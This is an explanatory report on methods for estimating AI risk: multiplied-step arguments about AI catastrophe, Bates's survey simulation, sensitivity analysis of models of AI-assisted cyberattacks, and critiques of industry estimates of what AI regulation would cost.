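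Listing many routes can distort an estimate too, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns. Suppose an analyst lists 20 independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each a modest-sounding 5% chance. The chance that at least one happens is then 64%. If the true chance of each is 0.1%, the total is only 2%. An analyst who treats 5% as a cautious answer to any unfamiliar question will get a high estimate from a long list of routes and a low one from a long list of steps.

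The disagreement about AI is partly over whether catastrophe or survival is the outcome that depends on several things all happening. Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, argued that survival requires several things to go right, and put the risk above 77%. He expects many organisations to build advanced AI, and thinks any one of them could cause the catastrophe. Others reply that humanity got through earlier dangers without a complete plan, so a list of things that must all go right is too demanding.

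### A simulation that gave 1.6%

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is the best-known attempt to allow for uncertainty in Carlsmith's steps. Bates, who has a background in health economics, wrote the essay for a contest that the Future Fund, a charitable fund, ran to test its own views on AI. The essay concludes that the best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

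Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps but assumed that human-level AI already existed, set no deadline for the catastrophe and excluded catastrophes that people deliberately told AI to cause. The average answers to the six questions multiply to 18.7%.

Bates then ran a simulation to represent the spread of opinion. In each of 5,000 runs, it picked one respondent's answer to each of the six questions at random and multiplied the answers. A single run might combine one person's view of how hard it is to make AI safe with another's view of whether humanity could contain it. About 51% of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

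Bates explains that the results are low because high and low answers don't cancel out when multiplied. Multiplying four steps at 60% and one at 10% gives about 1%. Adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change the result, and no step can go above 100% to make up for a very low one. Bates argues that people who reason about AI risk overlook this and so overestimate the danger.

### What uncertainty does to a product

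A simpler chain shows which part of this claim is right. Suppose a catastrophe needs six steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. The average for each step is 0.6. If the six values are independent, the possible results are:

| Steps at 0.9 | Steps at 0.3 | Chance of this mix | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1.6% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 5 | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4 | 23.4% | 0.7% |
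| 3 | 3 | 31.3% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 2 | 23.4% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 9.4% | 17.7% |
| 6 | 0 | 1.6% | 53.1% |

The median risk is 2.0%, and there is a 66% chance that the risk is below 3%. But the mean is 4.7%, the same figure we get by multiplying six 0.6s together and ignoring the uncertainty. The bottom two rows have a combined chance of 11% but account for more than half of the mean.

For any two uncertain probabilities X and Y,

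mean of (X × Y) = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

where the covariance measures how far they rise and fall together. If they are independent it is zero, so uncertainty about the steps leaves the mean of the product unchanged. It lowers the median, and a report that switches from the mean to the median will show a lower risk although nothing about the danger has changed.

If the six steps instead rise and fall together, so that all are 0.9 or all are 0.3, the risk is either 53.1% or 0.07%. The mean is then 26.6%, nearly six times the earlier figure. The steps in Carlsmith's argument could also move together. For example, if governments are less competent than he assumes, his probabilities for $1 trillion of damage and for the loss of control afterwards are both too low.

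The same example shows what Yudkowsky means by proper conditioning. A forecaster who doesn't know whether every step has a 90% chance or every step has a 30% chance should give the first step 60%. If that step happens, the higher value becomes more likely, so the forecaster should give the second step 75%. The remaining steps should get about 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, and the product of all six is 26.6%. A forecaster who gives every step 60% gets 4.7%.

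Bates acknowledges that the simulation is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. It draws each answer from a random respondent, which removes any tendency for the same people to be pessimistic at every step. In reply to a reader's question, Bates kept each person's answers together, and the result rose from 1.6% to 2.3%, though missing answers may account for some of the difference.

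### Which average gives the probability

Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, one of the averaging methods compared in the previous section. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean of the same 5,000 runs is 9.65%. Multiplying the arithmetic means of the six survey questions, without simulation, gives 9.74%. The last two figures nearly match because the simulation treats the steps as independent, and they differ only because of missing answers and random variation.

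The apparent fall from 18.7% to 1.6% is largely an effect of the averaging. Bates got 18.7% by taking the geometric mean of odds for each question and then multiplying, and 1.6% by multiplying first and then taking the geometric mean of odds. With arithmetic means, the answer is just under 10% in either order.

Several readers of the essay argued that only the arithmetic mean gives the probability of the event. One challenged the 1.6% using Bates's results, in which the risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the runs. If those runs represent possible worlds, they alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the total risk.

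Another reader proposed a bet on an event whose chance is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. If the bet wins $80 when the event happens and loses $20 when it doesn't, it is worth $5 on average at 25%. Someone who used 9% would turn it down.

Bates replied that the survey answers are forecasts, and that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for combining forecasts from different people. Some critics agreed on this point. One of them suggested using the geometric mean to combine respondents' answers to each question, then taking the arithmetic mean over the remaining uncertainty about the risk. Bates doubted that either average was clearly right for these data, and said the essay's main point was that people should look at the whole distribution.

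To explain why the distribution matters, Bates imagined a house with a 10% yearly chance of fire. A builder tells the owner that the risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% if he didn't. The owner should find out who did it, then either replace the wiring or do very little. The example is a good argument for research into which kind of world we live in, but such research doesn't lower the average risk. For the average to be 10%, about 18% of such houses must have the bad wiring. Most owners face a risk of only 1%, but an insurer who can't tell the houses apart still has to charge them all for a 10% risk.

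Bates borrowed the simulation method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have found no alien civilisations when there seem to be so many places for them. The method suits that problem because the aim is to estimate the probability that there are no others. A small chance of a very crowded galaxy can greatly raise the average number of civilisations without making an empty galaxy much less likely. The probability of an AI catastrophe, however, is an average over possible worlds, so a small chance of a very dangerous world counts fully towards it.

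The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few very low answers. When a reader asked about outliers, Bates removed the most extreme 10% of responses, and the figure rose to about 7%. Neither 7% nor the arithmetic mean of just under 10% is a good estimate of the real risk, because both come from 42 volunteers already interested in the subject.

### Doubt about the structure itself

The simulation covers parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values in a model whose form the analyst accepts. Critics were more concerned about structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether Carlsmith's chain has the right form. One argued that people who answer a series of unfamiliar questions tend to give probabilities near 50%, so any survey built on a long chain of steps to catastrophe will produce a low estimate of risk, while a survey built on a list of things that must go right for humanity to survive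 would produce a high one. The critic thought both results would be misleading and suggested taking a weighted average of several models' estimates.

Bates agreed that the structure deserved its own analysis but had found no alternative to use. A search of two online AI-risk forums turned up eleven sets of estimates, Carlsmith's own and ten from reviewers who used his steps. Bates thought that people who preferred a different structure should publish one with numbers, and found it strange that almost nobody had. The complaint is fair, but the lack of a published alternative doesn't make Carlsmith's chain correct. Bates later narrowed the essay's wording to say that it covered only catastrophes "of this particular kind".

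As a check, Bates merged some steps, leaving four. Very low results became less common, while the geometric mean hardly changed. This tests the effect of the number of steps but still assumes a single route. The essay notes a more serious limitation. The model treats AI as one system that humanity either contains or doesn't, but containing one system would not guarantee containing the next.

### An interactive version

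Other researchers later turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model that runs in a web browser. Users can set the six probabilities themselves or load the answers of the AI safety researchers whom Open Philanthropy asked to review the report. Multiplying each reviewer's probabilities gives overall estimates with a median of about 9%. A few reviewers have no overall estimate because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's steps, so the median may leave out some of those who object most strongly to the argument's structure.

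Users can also widen the uncertainty around each step. With Carlsmith's own values, this lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% and the mean only slightly. The mean falls because the builders held each step's median fixed as they widened the range. They concluded that the drop in risk is an illusion.

They also pointed out that uncertainty has the opposite effect if survival requires a chain of successes. In the example with six steps at 0.9 or 0.3, suppose each step is a problem that humanity must solve. The mean chance of survival is 4.7% and the median is 2.0%, so the mean risk is 95.3% and the median risk is 98.0%. The same uncertainty that put the median risk below the mean in the first version now puts it above the mean. Rewording Carlsmith's argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe would not reverse the effect, because any one of them would be enough for survival.

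Another control sets how much weight Carlsmith's chain gets relative to broader arguments, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe or the tendency of more intelligent species to displace others. Users rate how strongly each argument supports predicting a catastrophe, and the model combines these ratings with the chain's result. The builders proposed adding a model in which survival requires several successes and a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument, but they had built neither by the time of publication, so users could change the numbers and weights but not the steps.

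## How does sensitivity analysis show which assumption drives the result?

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs or structure to see how much the result changes. Two models of AI-assisted cyberattacks are well suited to it because many of their inputs are published.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method with six steps:

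1. Choose a manageable set of attack scenarios.
2. Split each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate the baseline risk, without AI.
4. Pick indicators of AI ability, such as test scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if AI reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

To check the third step, they asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve baseline probabilities, including three they had falsified. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer.

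Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine scenarios. These are phishing by amateurs, data theft with purchased passwords, theft of logins for resale, attacks that flood a service with traffic, ransomware against small and against large companies, sabotage of small and of large infrastructure, and espionage by the most capable states. In each scenario, the yearly damage is a product of four factors:

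damage a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They estimate this at three levels of AI capability. At the baseline, AI gives attackers no useful help. The "state of the art" is the best AI of late 2025, which solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and 12.5% of those in BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. At the "saturated" level, AI solves even the hardest tasks in both. By July 2026, AI was already close to this level on Cybench, with a top score of about 93%, according to Anterola and colleagues.

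Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine took part in two rounds with a discussion in between. Each had to give about 50 estimates per round, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented experts and supplied the estimates, and one human specialist checked them for implausible values.

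### Changing one input, then two

Murray and colleagues calculate the baseline for the small-company scenario by multiplying 10 criminal groups by 200 attempts per group, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success, which gives $102 million a year. The simplest sensitivity test moves one input across its 90% range and holds the others fixed. The last column is calculated by hand from the published ranges.

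| Input | Low, best and high estimates | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per group | 75, 200, 500 | $38 million to $255 million |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.3 million, $0.65 million, $1.5 million | $58 million to $208 million |
| Chance that the attackers' software runs | 20%, 50%, 90% | $41 million to $184 million |
| Chance of getting into the network | 25%, 60%, 90% | $43 million to $153 million |
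| Average ransom per attack | $50,000, $165,000, $400,000 | $88 million to $131 million |

The number of attempts matters most here and the ransom least. But doubling any factor in a product doubles the result, so this ranking mostly reflects how wide a range the analyst gave each input. An input whose range is too narrow will seem to matter less than it does.

The test also misses interactions between assumptions. If the number of attempts and the chance that the software runs are both at their high estimates, the damage is $459 million. Adding their separate effects to the baseline would give only $337 million. Ability and willingness interact in the same way in Righetti's bioterrorism model.

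Some inputs are linked, so a sensitivity analysis shouldn't vary them separately. Murray and colleagues weighed three estimates of the attempts per group: 150 from the staff time an attack takes, 350 from criminals' past successes, and 400 from the regular income a gang needs. They calculated the last two by dividing a number of successes by a success rate of about 10%. If the true rate were 20%, both estimates would halve and the number of successful attacks would stay the same. An analyst who doubled the success rate but kept the attempts fixed would double the estimated damage for no good reason. The success rate only partly determines the number of attempts, because Murray and colleagues gave more weight to the estimate of 150. Still, at the 6.4% success rate they eventually used, the other two estimates would be about 550 and 625, both above the top of their range for attempts.

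Testing every pair among a dozen inputs takes 66 comparisons and still leaves out combinations of three.

### Which factor accounts for the spread?

A Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs together, and the analyst can then estimate how much each one contributes to the spread of results. For ransomware attacks on small companies, Murray and colleagues publish the ranges given by the language model's simulated experts. The table shows the ratio of the top of each 90% range to the bottom.

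| Factor | Top ÷ bottom, late-2025 AI | Share of spread | Top ÷ bottom, saturated AI | Share of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 34 | 45% | 13 | 33% |
| Number of groups | 16 | 27% | 12 | 31% |
| Attempts per group | 8 | 16% | 10 | 26% |
| Recovery cost | 7 | 13% | 4 | 10% |
| Total damage | 199 | | 96 | |

The shares come from a hand calculation that assumes the factors are independent and that each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Each factor's share is then proportional to the square of the logarithm of that factor's ratio. Combining the four ratios under these assumptions gives 200 and 91 for the total, close to the simulated 199 and 96, so the approximation works well here.

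Murray and colleagues use a more general measure, Borgonovo's delta, which compares the whole distribution of results before and after the analyst learns the value of one input:

δ = ½ × average of Σ |P(result) − P(result, given the input)|

The sum runs over all possible results, and the average over all values of the input. Delta is 0 if learning the input would not change the probability of any result. Suppose there are either 10 or 100 attacks, each costing either $1 million or $2 million, and all four combinations are equally likely. The total is then $10 million, $20 million, $100 million or $200 million, with a 25% chance of each. If the analyst learns that there are 10 attacks, only the first two totals remain possible, with a 50% chance of each. All four probabilities have changed by 25 percentage points, and half the sum of those changes is 0.5.

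The cost per attack also has a delta of 0.5, even though it is uncertain only by a factor of two and the number of attacks is uncertain by a factor of ten. Smooth distributions rarely give such a stark result, but delta always measures how much probability moves, not how far it moves in dollars.

In the nine scenarios, knowing any single factor would leave much of the uncertainty in place. Murray and colleagues infer from this that all four factors contribute similarly, but their contributions can still differ widely. In the small-company scenario with late-2025 AI, no factor accounts for more than half of the spread, but the chance of success contributes more than three times as much to it as the recovery cost does.

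They also find that in almost every scenario the distribution of damage gets wider as AI improves. For small-company ransomware, the 90% range widens in dollars, from $9 million–$1.7 billion with late-2025 AI to $30 million–$2.9 billion with saturated AI, but the ratio of the top of the range to the bottom falls from 199 to 96. The human experts' distributions for the same scenario developed longer tails as AI improved, while the simulated experts' showed no clear pattern.

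### Dividing up an increase

A factor can be very uncertain and still explain little of the increase in risk from AI. Suppose AI doubles the number of attacks from 100 to 200 and raises the success rate from 10% to 15%, and each success costs $1 million. Damage rises from $10 million to $30 million. If the analyst changes the number of attacks first, it accounts for $10 million of the increase. If she changes it second, it accounts for $15 million. The Shapley value averages each factor's contribution over every possible order, which gives $12.5 million to the number of attacks and $7.5 million to the success rate.

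Murray and colleagues calculate Shapley values on a logarithmic scale, where the order of the factors makes no difference. They find that no factor is the main driver in all nine scenarios, and that the number of attempts per attacker is never the largest driver. They scale the shares to 100% in each scenario, so a scenario in which damage rose by 5% can look the same as one in which it rose tenfold. Their calculation also compares only the means, so it does not show which factors are uncertain.

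Late-2025 AI raises the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs, and saturated AI raises it further. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, late-2025 AI appears to lower the damage. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. But it also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulation uses a curve with this mean:

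mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

With a best guess of 10, the mean is 23 if the limits are 0 and 100, but 11 if they are 5 and 20. At least part of the apparent benefit of AI therefore comes from the shape of the ranges.

Replacing human experts with experts simulated by a language model is also a sensitivity test, and here it changes the result greatly. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected much larger increases in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large, whereas moving the most influential input in the first table across its whole range changes the result by a factor of less than seven. Murray and colleagues suspect that the language model's totals are too low, which would affect all eight scenarios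 that have no human estimates. No record of real attacks yet shows which group is closer to the truth.

### Changing the structure

The tests so far leave the model's structure unchanged. A structural test might give attackers several ways to complete a step instead of one. If they have three independent ways, each with a 10% chance of working, the step's chance of success rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and the result of the whole chain nearly triples.

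The number of steps is also a structural choice. Murray and colleagues explain that small, specific steps are easier for experts to estimate and show where better defences would help most. But a detailed list leaves out some routes that an expert judging the whole attack would have allowed for. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate each step, so the combined numbers may not describe any real attack. Murray and colleagues split the chance of success into many steps and keep the other factors coarse.

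Their cyber model also holds defences constant as AI improves. More profitable attacks should attract more criminals, which would increase the damage, while heavy losses should lead companies to spend more on protection, which would reduce it. Changing the model's present inputs cannot properly represent these effects. Testing them requires changing the model's structure, and such tests can cover only the structures that someone has thought of.

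### When does the verdict change?

Anterola and colleagues use their model to judge how a company could release an AI system. They multiply the number of attempts, the success rate and the harm per success for ten kinds of attack, as described earlier, and then apply a multiplier *s* for the type of release *r*:

added harm under release *r* = *s*_r × added harm with public access

The multiplier is 1 for public access through a company's service, about 0.5 to 0.6 for a service with stronger safety filters, and 2 for open weights, where anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. For trusted access, where the company vets its customers, it rises from 0.001 for the least skilled attackers to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. None of these multipliers has a published source.

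The calculation is for Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. Under the central values, public access adds $67.9 billion of harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, access would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public level (1 ÷ 67.9). Anterola and colleagues then vary the cybercrime baseline across the 90% interval around GovAI's $500 billion estimate.

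| Type of release | Baseline of $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with stronger filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Trusted access | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Use inside the company only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

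The first three types of release exceed $1 billion in every case in the table and the last two never do, so no verdict changes. The figures are proportional to the baseline, so public access would pass only if the baseline were below about $7.4 billion, less than half the losses victims reported to the FBI in 2024. Trusted access would fail only if the baseline were above about $1.6 trillion, as the Cybersecurity Ventures figure is.

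The table varies only one input, but the conclusion about trusted access depends more on the multipliers. If every multiplier were just over three times its assumed value, trusted access would fail at the central baseline. It would also fail if vetting left the least skilled attackers with 2.7% of the exposure they have under public access, instead of the assumed 0.1%.

A change in the model's structure can have the same effect. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI brings additional attacks and apply AI's higher success rates only to those, so existing attackers gain nothing. If existing attackers in the lower three of the model's five skill tiers also got the higher success rates, the added harm from public access would be about $164 billion. For trusted access, it would be $0.8 billion at the central baseline and $1.6 billion at the top of the range. Under that assumption, the verdict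 would change at a baseline of a little over $600 billion, well inside the interval.

The conclusion about public access is much harder to change. The next table shows three changes that favour release, first separately and then together. The assumption about defence matters because the published calculation includes no benefit to defenders from AI.

| Changes to the calculation for public access | Added harm a year |
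|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| Baseline of $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| AI adds a tenth as many attacks | $6.8 billion |
| Defensive AI prevents half the added harm from the two least skilled tiers | $43.1 billion |
| Lower baseline and fewer attacks | $1.4 billion |
| Lower baseline and better defence | $8.6 billion |
| Fewer attacks and better defence | $4.3 billion |
| All three | $0.9 billion |

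Only all three changes together reverse the verdict. None is absurd on its own. In the published calculation, AI increases attacks in the three lower tiers by 10% to 20%. A tenth of that increase is 1% to 2%, which no measurement rules out. But anyone using this model to defend public release would have to argue for all three changes.

A drawback of such a stable verdict is that the calculation would lead to rejecting public access even for a system that could not complete the simulated attack. If Mythos Preview had failed all ten attempts, the model would still give $49.9 billion, because most of the total comes from phishing, fraud and other crime by less skilled attackers, and the assumed increase in those crimes does not depend on the test result. Anterola and colleagues reply that their proposed trigger for extra safeguards, any reliable success in the simulated attack, does not rely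 on the dollar figures. That is a reasonable defence of the trigger, but it means the dollar model contributes little to the decision.

Anterola and colleagues give single values without running a Monte Carlo simulation. A simulation would not necessarily have made the figures more trustworthy. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that her estimates of the number of added attacks, the success rate and the harm per success are each within a factor of 1.2 of the true value. For trusted access, the simulated 90% range would be $0.23 billion to $0.43 billion, well below the limit. If she allowed a factor of 3 instead, the range would be $0.05 billion to $2.1 billion. No data favour 1.2 over 3, so the narrow range would only reflect her guess about how wrong she could be. It is more useful to look for inputs that could plausibly change the decision. For trusted access, these include the multipliers,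 so the paper treats them as targets for independent audits of how well vetting and monitoring work.

### Why there is no figure for biological risk

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons but do not put numbers into it. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate over a whole attack, and the death toll is hypothetical. They argue that biological estimates differ in kind from cyber estimates because there are no outcomes to check them against, whereas incident data can correct a wrong cyber estimate. The contrast is weaker in practice, because they fitted their cyber inputs to add up to $500 billion and have not yet checked them against separate data for each type of attack.

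They also found no suitable test of AI ability. The simulated network attack covers the whole sequence, but no biological test combines that coverage with room for higher scores and acceptance across companies. The closest are Anthropic's trials with experts. Help from one model multiplied the scores of participants' plans by 1.82 and help from the next by 1.97, but a third model was slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be chance.

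The structure is also disputed. If an attacker needs every step to succeed, better information from AI makes little difference while the physical steps remain very difficult. The chance of success is higher than this single chain implies if some steps have several alternative routes. Righetti faced the same lack of data and still published a number. Anterola and colleagues instead specify what a future threshold would need: expert estimates for each step, and a simulation in which AI at least doubles the chance of success at the 90th percentile, with the gains concentrated in the physical and hands-on steps.

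## How do opponents of AI rules estimate the harm that rules would do?

Some opponents of AI rules add up what companies would spend on compliance and the investment they would cancel. Others count the benefits that rules would delay or prevent, including saved lives, or warn of falling behind rival countries.

Estimates of the harm that AI rules would do need a baseline. Some of the costs they count may also be transfers, which move money from one party to another without making the two poorer overall. A fine that a company pays to a government is a transfer, but the hours its engineers spend on paperwork are a real loss. An estimate that leaves out the harm a rule prevents gives only the rule's gross cost.

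### €31 billion for the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. In July 2021, three months after the European Commission proposed the act, the Center for Data Innovation estimated that the law would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%. Ben Mueller, an analyst at the center, announced the figures in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* and said they start from the Commission's own impact assessment. The center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which Tech Monitor describes as a pro-industry US think tank.

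The numbers come from a cost study for the Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated what it would cost to meet the law's requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness for an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. For each requirement, they listed the tasks, estimated how long they would take and multiplied the time by a wage of €32 an hour. With outside services and extra staff, the total was €29,277 a year, or 17% of the system's value. They estimated the number of systems by dividing forecasts of AI investment by €170,000.

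The study then reduces its estimate by about 9% in the early years and 36% by 2025, because companies already do some of the required work, such as testing accuracy. It reduces the estimate further by assuming that only 10% of systems are high-risk. Adding up the study's yearly figures for the EU from 2021 to 2025 shows the effect of each step.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Fast growth in AI investment | Slow growth |
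|---|---|---|
| The rules cover all AI, and companies do none of the work already | €31.3 billion | €13.6 billion |
| Companies already do part of the work | €24.2 billion | €10.4 billion |
| The rules cover 10% of AI | €2.4 billion | €1.0 billion |

The center's €31 billion matches the highest figure in the table. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by the study's own team, objects that the 17% does not apply to most AI systems, and does not fully apply even to most high-risk ones. Together, these two corrections make the estimate 13 times smaller. Excluding the systems to which the 17% does not apply makes it ten times smaller by itself.

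The center's own analysis does not support full coverage either, because it classed only about 35% of the economy's sectors, by value, as high-risk. That share would give an estimate of roughly €11 billion before allowing for existing practice. CEPS considers even 35% far too high, because the law covers particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not other systems.

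Mueller defended his €31 billion figure in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), saying that it accounts for the cost of a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to show that it complies. Commission staff answered that most companies making AI already have one. The €31 billion does not appear to include this cost, since the study's other compliance costs add up to that amount. The center did include it in another figure, up to €400,000 for a small business with one high-risk product. CEPS thinks the center added €330,000 for setting up the procedures to €71,400 for a year's maintenance. The center calculated that the €400,000 would take about 40% of the profits of a business with €10 million in turnover. In later years, maintenance alone would take about 7%.

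The predicted fall in investment also conflicts with the €31 billion estimate. Companies don't pay compliance costs for systems they don't build, so if investment fell by a fifth, compliance costs would fall by about a fifth too.

The study's lower estimate also has weaknesses. It assumes 10% coverage, and the Commission's range of 5% to 15% would give €1.2 billion to €3.6 billion with fast growth. Most experts at a workshop told Renda and colleagues that the rate of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling that rate would raise the cost per system by 37%. The study excludes outside legal advice, and the totals in the table also exclude certification, which costs €16,800 to €23,000 per system. If every high-risk system in 2025 had needed outside certification, the cost for that year would have roughly doubled.

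Neither total subtracts any benefit from the rules. A broader analysis of possible British rules, done for the UK government, modelled compliance costs, companies leaving the market, lower research spending, and the effects of changes in consumer trust on data sharing and productivity.

The forecasts also used the wrong dates. The Act entered into force only in August 2024, and its main duties for high-risk systems were not due to apply before August 2026, so most of the costs predicted for 2021 to 2025 could not have occurred in those years.

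In March 2026, DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, put the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. The 2021 study also gives a figure of €3.3 billion, but as its high estimate for the whole world in 2025. Its matching figure for the EU is €0.7 billion. If DIGITALEUROPE took its number from the study, it overstated the European cost more than fourfold. The study's summary gives only the global total, which could explain such a mistake.

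### California's privacy rules

Opponents can also take their numbers from official impact assessments. In 2024 California's privacy agency proposed rules on automated decisions, cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. Behnke, Chang and colleagues did the economic analysis for the agency in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2024). According to *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024), in the California Chamber of Commerce's CalChamber Alert, they estimated that the rules would directly cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first full year and an average of $1.08 billion a year over ten years.

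CalChamber's later *California Privacy Protection Agency’s Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation* gives a larger total, attributing to the agency an estimate of $14 billion in costs and more than 100,000 lost jobs over ten years. But ten years at $1.08 billion a year is $10.8 billion. Adding the first year's $3.5 billion gives $14.3 billion, so the chamber may have counted the first year twice.

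Most of the agency's $3.5 billion estimate of first-year costs has little to do with AI. CMC (2024), a critique that the chamber published, divides the total into $2.1 billion for cybersecurity audits, $0.8 billion for automated decisions, $0.4 billion for updates to existing rules and $0.2 billion for risk assessments. The rules on automated decisions therefore account for less than a quarter. CMC's main objection is that the agency counted only wages and payments to contractors, which leaves out any losses from customers opting out of automated services or businesses withdrawing them. That is a fair criticism, although those losses would need to be estimated separately.

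The chamber's campaign page omits the benefits estimated in the same assessment. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024), the rules would save businesses $1.5 billion in 2027 and an average of almost $19 billion a year over ten years by reducing cybercrime. The agency did not quantify the benefits to consumers.

The average yearly saving of $19 billion is doubtful as well. If 2027 is the first of the ten years and the savings grow at a steady rate, they must rise by about 52% a year to reach $66 billion in the tenth. Scaling GovAI's $500 billion estimate for worldwide cybercrime by economic output gives about $18 billion for California. The average saving would roughly equal everything that cybercrime now costs the state, including spending on defence. That could be right only if cybercrime grew enormously or the agency started from a much higher baseline. Still, the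 average yearly cost would exceed the savings only if the agency had overstated them about 18-fold.

Counts of job losses can also overstate the net harm, because people who lose a job usually find another and the money spent on audits pays auditors. The chamber warns that businesses will move to other states, but those states would gain most of what California lost.

The final rules differ from the ones in these estimates. The agency's board voted in 2025 to weaken its draft, as LAist reported, and approved the rules that July. CalChamber then called the agency's economic analysis "paper-thin", which is hard to reconcile with using the agency's figures as evidence of the harm.

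### Frontier AI laws and federal preemption

The best-known objections to SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, were qualitative. Opponents said it would drive developers out of the state and discourage them from releasing models that anyone could download. To put a cost on this, an analyst would have to estimate how many developers would leave because of the bill and how much of their work would continue elsewhere.

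The direct cost of SB 53 is easier to bound because its most demanding duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer of that size that spent $5 million a year on compliance would be spending less than 1% of its revenue. A larger estimate would have to come from indirect effects, such as delayed releases.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would bring $600 billion in gains. Almost all of this comes from indirect effects, because about $561 billion is extra federal tax revenue through 2035. Tax moves money from households and companies to the government, so the gain to the country as a whole is the extra output that the government taxes. Federal revenue is about 17% of US output, so $561 billion in tax would require about $3.3 trillion in extra output, or a little under 1% of everything the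 country produces over the decade.

Laws like SB 53, which make a few large companies publish documents, seem unlikely to reduce output by that much. Stricter laws that differ from state to state might come closer, but most of those laws do not exist yet, so the estimate would depend on a forecast of what legislatures will pass. The estimate also leaves out harm that the state laws would prevent, except where that harm would have cost the federal government money.

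### Losing ground to rivals

Mueller predicts that the AI Act will let foreign competitors take market share from European businesses, but the €31 billion estimate does not include this loss. ITIF (2021) lists deterred investment, slower adoption of digital technology and entrepreneurs moving abroad as further costs, and says they cannot be quantified.

The Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, so an American competitor must meet the same requirements for its European customers. A European start-up could still be at a disadvantage if it has to pay for compliance before its first sale, while an American one can grow at home first. To estimate the loss, one would have to compare the start-up's sales with and without the Act. Comparing Europe with America would not be enough, because the two already differed in investment, energy prices and much else.

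Opponents often argue both that a rule will destroy the benefits of AI and that it will drive the work abroad. Both can happen, but the same investment can't be both lost and moved. Suppose a rule causes companies to withdraw €10 billion of investment from Europe, and they move €6 billion of it to the United States. Europe loses €10 billion, but the world loses only €4 billion. Some of the danger also moves with the work, which reduces the harm that the rule prevents.

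An estimate of how much a rule would harm a country in a military rivalry should be based on how many months of its lead the country would lose and how much those months are worth, not on market share. There is no accepted way to value those months.

### The lives lost to delay

In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that preventing AI which could have saved people is "a form of murder", as Fortune (2023) reported. He argued that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and AI could achieve together, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). These passages contain no number, but the calculation behind them is simple:

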